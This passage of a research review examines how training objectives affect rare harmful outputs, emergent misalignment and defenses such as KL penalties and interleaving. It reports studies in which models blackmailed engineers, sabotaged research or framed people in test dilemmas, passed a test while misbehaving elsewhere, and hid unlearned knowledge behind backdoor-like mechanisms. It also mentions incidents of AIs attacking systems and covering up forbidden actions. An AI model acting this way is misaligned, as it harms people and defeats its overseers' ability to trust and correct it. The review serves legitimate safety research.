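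Since the score covered only the first token of the answer, a model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none, so the trained version's leak rate on such prompts is probably below 0.04%.

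The training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts. The researchers tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds used in training, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also caution that training against any risk score can make that score a worse measure of risk.

Their results show that training can change how far a forecast is off. If developers forecast a model's worst cases before and after DPO, the two forecasts could therefore differ because the error changed, even if the risk did not.

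### Before-and-after measurements

Angell and colleagues measured only models that had already gone through safety training. Their results show that rare harmful answers remain after such training, but not that the training made them more likely. The models may well have complied with the same requests far more often before that training. To show that an objective raised the rate of a harm, researchers have to measure the model before and after training with that objective, using the same prompts and the same judge. To attribute the increase to the objective rather than the data, they would also have to train a second model on the same data with a different objective.

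Reichherzer and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison at low rates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of secure code and counted how often it still wrote code that failed a security test. In their simplest task, comparing two secret tokens, 2,000 samples typically contained no failure either before or after fine-tuning. A clean result of this size only limits both rates to 0.15%, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It took several hundred thousand samples to establish that failures had become rarer. For longer pieces of code, they compared an earlier and a later stage of the same fine-tuning:

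| Code for | Failures at the earlier stage | Failures at the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading YAML files | 25 of 5,824 (0.43%) | 8 of 100,000 (0.008%) |
| Choosing a key size | 37 of 5,120 (0.72%) | 18 of 200,192 (0.009%) |
| Encrypting data | 20 of 5,120 (0.39%) | 21 of 175,104 (0.012%) |
| Checking signed web tokens | 72 of 5,120 (1.4%) | 23 of 20,480 (0.11%) |
| Handling regular expressions | 148 of 5,120 (2.9%) | 29 of 150,016 (0.019%) |
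| Handling web addresses | 79 of 5,120 (1.5%) | 47 of 30,720 (0.15%) |

All six rates fell, by factors of 10 to 150. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a rare failure much rarer when the training data demonstrate the correct alternative, but not evidence about harms that the data leave out, like D.

The training for the first task taught the model only to load YAML files with a safe function. In all eight failures at the later stage, the model called the safe function but failed the test because its code didn't catch a certain error. The training had not addressed this kind of failure, and the totals cannot show whether it had become rarer or more common.

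Reichherzer and colleagues also developed a more efficient way to make such comparisons. It measures failures in a less safe version of the model, where they are common, and uses them to extrapolate the failure rates of the models under study. With about 1,000 judged samples and a larger number of unjudged ones, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. If two estimates err by that much in opposite directions, their ratio is off by a factor of nine. The method would therefore still detect a hundredfold rise but could miss a fivefold one. It needs a version of the model in which the failure is common and a program that recognizes the failure, so it only works for failures that developers already have in mind.

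Most other before-and-after studies concern harms that are common enough to count in a small test, and they use ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

- *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed 40 training runs on harmless data with eight models. In 22 of them, the model ended up refusing harmful requests less reliably.
- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores rose substantially in three models after one pass through Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers.
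- In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a model refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 62.3% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The test was so small that the first drop could be chance.
- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how toxic the answers were when a model did not refuse. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average, the maximum and the spread for a Mistral model, while the average for a Llama model changed much less.

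Training can therefore make harmful answers more likely even when the data contain none. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, preference training with DPO multiplied the odds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct would comply with a training request by about 5.8. The same shift would raise a one-in-a-million probability of compliance to about six in a million. However, the experiment measured compliance at common rates, and whether the same shift occurs at rare ones is unknown.

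No published study appears to measure whether DPO or RLHF raised the rate of a rare harm that the training data did not cover. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* warns that training can introduce rare, unwanted behaviors that standard evaluations often miss. It aims to find such behaviors before release, but does not measure how often they occur under each objective.

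Existing tools are enough to make the missing measurement. If preference training raised the probability of a harmful answer from 10^-6 to 10^-4 on each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, repeating the test by Angell and colleagues before and after training would clearly show the increase. With 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer would rise from about 1% to 63%. If the probability rose for only one request, however, the test could miss the change, because that request would produce only one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time.

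## Whether control holds on prompts outside the training data

The DPO loss, the KL penalty, the unlikelihood loss and PRO's constraint are all averages over training prompts, so the model's behavior on other prompts doesn't affect them. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the four probabilities unchanged on a training prompt but raises the probability of the harmful response D to 0.2501 on a second prompt. The divergence on the second prompt is 1.78 nats, but a KL penalty computed on the first is still zero.

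Through the shared weights, a small step of size η on the loss L(x) for a training prompt x changes the log-probability of a response y′ to another prompt x′ by about

−η ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇L(x)

If each prompt had its own weights, this product would be zero. In a real network it can be positive or negative, and its size depends on how the network represents the two prompts.

A model with only two adjustable numbers, w and u, illustrates the consequence for the KL penalty. Increasing w raises D's logit on every prompt, while increasing u raises it only on medical prompts. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice continues until w + u reaches 5. Because the two numbers have the same gradient, each ends at 2.5. D's probability on non-medical prompts therefore rises from 0.0001 to 0.0012, although the training data contained none of those prompts.

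A KL penalty on the medical prompts depends only on w + u. If it holds the sum to 3, w ends at 1.5, so the penalty reduces the effect on other prompts only by making the model learn less about its task. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts depends only on w, so a strong enough penalty keeps w near zero while u rises to 5.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer harmless programming requests with code that contained hidden vulnerabilities. The models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues write that it was strong in GPT-4o and much weaker in the smaller Qwen2.5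 models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it consistently in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, by training a very small add-on to a few layers. Training data that doesn't look harmful can also cause the effect, as unpopular aesthetic preferences did in one case.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models, each fine-tuned on a single topic, gave misaligned answers to 168 questions outside that topic, with eight answers sampled per question. The rate was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model.

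They also measured how fine-tuning changed the log-likelihood of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, using fixed pairs of answers. On 50 pairs, the average shift towards the misaligned answer was between 0.41 and 0.47 in all three models. On ten further pairs it was about 0.29. The medical model had written these answers, yet the finance and sports models moved towards the misaligned ones about as much. This suggests that the three kinds of data cause much the same change in the model, although the researchers had selected the 50 pairs from the medical model's outputs, so the sizes of the shifts may not be typical.

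Other researchers question how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Most of the apparent rapid recovery after training on a few good examples came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same outputs with another judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The rates above are therefore good evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread, but weaker evidence of how far they spread.

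### Safety loss from ordinary data

Harmless data can have the same effect to a lesser degree. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on secure code, misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.08% to 1.34%.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested how reliably fine-tuning makes models less safe. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, using versions without safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Both models complied with substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning on either dataset.

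The size of the rise depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one random seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. Someone who compared two training objectives by running each only once could mistake a difference this large for an effect of the objective. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, however, the model became less compliant. They take this as a sign that OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

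To test whether the new content or fine-tuning itself was responsible, they kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these answers did far less damage. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one pass, though by the end of training it was slightly below its starting level.

Fine-tuning on human-written answers plausibly changes a model's refusals more than fine-tuning on the model's own answers. If the answers are ordinary samples from the starting model, the average gradient of the supervised loss is zero at the start of training, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1. Human-written answers differ systematically from the model's own, so they shift the weights in a consistent direction, and part of that shift changes the refusals.

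### Why the narrow solution is harder to learn

A model could in principle learn a narrow solution, giving bad medical advice and changing nothing else. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that the broad solution is easier to learn because it requires a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. The broad solution also requires a smaller change in the model with two numbers. The narrow solution, with w = 0 and u = 5, is 5 from the starting point. The broad solution, with both at 2.5, fits the medical data equally well and is only 3.54 away. Gradient descent from zero finds the broad solution.

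Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, hoping to reach a different minimum of the loss. They tried 29 schedules, according to the workshop version of the paper. None both improved alignment on general questions and reached a training loss as low as that of the ordinary runs. This fits the explanation by Soligo and colleagues, although testing one model on one topic can't show that no schedule would work.

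The damage also varied across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer a question from the activations that question produced in the model before narrow training. Developers might use these predictions to choose which unrelated prompts to test.

### Defenses during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to stop misalignment from spreading beyond the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 examples. They then asked general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

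A defense should also let the model learn its task. The researchers therefore measured how often the model gave bad answers on the trained topic, since a defense that stops the model from learning these answers may also stop it from learning harmless ones. They also trained the model on an algebra task in which the operation symbols swap meanings.

The defenses work as follows:

- The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, compares the trained and original models on the fine-tuning data itself.
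- LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.
- Persona vectors add an activation pattern for "evil" during training, so that the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the data.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, and leaves this instruction out afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary harmless examples, here equal to 5% of the data.

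The first three columns of figures average the results for the four datasets, and the last averages three versions of the algebra task:

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained topic | Algebra task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
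| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% |
| Interleaving, original model's answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% | |

The KL penalty on the training data cut misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90%, although it was not computed on any of those questions. It also roughly halved what the model learned on the trained topic and stopped it from learning the algebra task at all. The two-number model predicts this pattern, but in log-odds the penalty undid about half of the shift on general questions and only a quarter of the shift on the trained topic.

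The loss of accuracy may be smaller on realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller model, a KL penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Persona vectors, at the strength used in the table, lowered it to 38.3%, below the model's 66.3% before training.

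The last row of the table comes close to a test of a KL penalty on unrelated prompts. Kaczér and colleagues call this version "on-policy", but the answers come from the original model, which is the reference model here, rather than the model being trained. If these answers are ordinary samples, the average supervised loss on them equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, as in the derivation by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, so training on them applies a forward KL penalty on the unrelated prompts. This training reduced broad misalignment almost as much as the penalty on the training data did, and it did not weaken the effect of training on the trained topic, again as the simple model predicts. Forward KL does little against outputs that are very rare under the reference model, so this result for common misbehavior may not carry over to a response like D.

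Selecting the mixed-in examples worked better still. Each candidate has the score

(L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where L_al is its average loss per token under the aligned model, L_mis is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps answers with a very low L_al from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so the fine-tuned model can't fit it well while becoming misaligned. The researchers removed refusals from the selection because too many of them made the model's answers to general questions incoherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

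Each figure for the 7B model comes from a single run. The pattern was similar in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, except that inoculation prompting worked well. Even the best defenses left about ten times as many misaligned answers as the original model gave. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty protects only while it is active. Misalignment spread again after very little further training without the penalty.

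### When good training spreads

The same mechanism can help developers if narrow training on good behavior also generalizes broadly. Qureshi calls this possibility "emergent alignment" in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Nearly all of its training in harmless behavior had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned before fine-tuning from stories about AI. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

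They fine-tuned the model on several datasets, all with ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

| Additional training data | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, model declines | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% or less |
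| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so these prompts are much less like the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data modeled on the test. But nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the final step of making the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why.

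The loss was the same in every row, and the behavior was the same in the rows where the model declines. Most of the difference came from the reasons given in the answers. This is hard to explain from the objective, which only raises the probability of the demonstrated text. It suggests that developers who want control on new prompts should look at the content of their labeled responses as well as the loss.

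A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas modeled on the test did not lower misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because the model can stop failing the test while most of its misbehavior remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

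They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, before any chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

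In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The post explains the team's priorities and doesn't report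 a controlled comparison, so it can't show how often training fails to carry over. It is still informative because the team investigates such failures in models that have already had extensive alignment training.

The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that broad improvement is possible, while Lindsey's remark concerns how often it happens. Kutasov and colleagues needed several attempts to find data that generalized. Their most obvious choice, examples that closely resembled the test, lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

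### Tests of the four approaches on new prompts

Kaczér and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly by measuring harm on questions far from the training data. Developers can apply the penalty to any prompt they choose, because computing it requires only the two models' probabilities and no labels.

Some direct evidence also comes from training on the model's own samples. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests. When they kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied developer instructions, behavior in the dilemmas improved noticeably faster. Extending this approach to new prompts requires a scorer that judges them correctly.

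Most of the evidence on named bad outputs comes from unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that other developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge behind backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it, so a prompt that avoids the mechanism might recover it. Tests of the unlikelihood loss are less relevant because Welleck and colleagues applied it to repetition.

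Chittepu and colleagues tested one constraint on totals, their limits on the cost distribution, with adversarial prompts from outside the training data and saw modest gains. Guo and colleagues tested another, PRO, on new prompts only for the general quality of the answers, and Asadi and colleagues did the same for C2-DPO. PRO's constraint also can't be extended to new prompts in the way a KL penalty can. The hyper response groups all the unlabeled responses to a prompt, so when no responses are labeled it contains every possible response, and its probability is 1 for any model, however harmful the model's answers.
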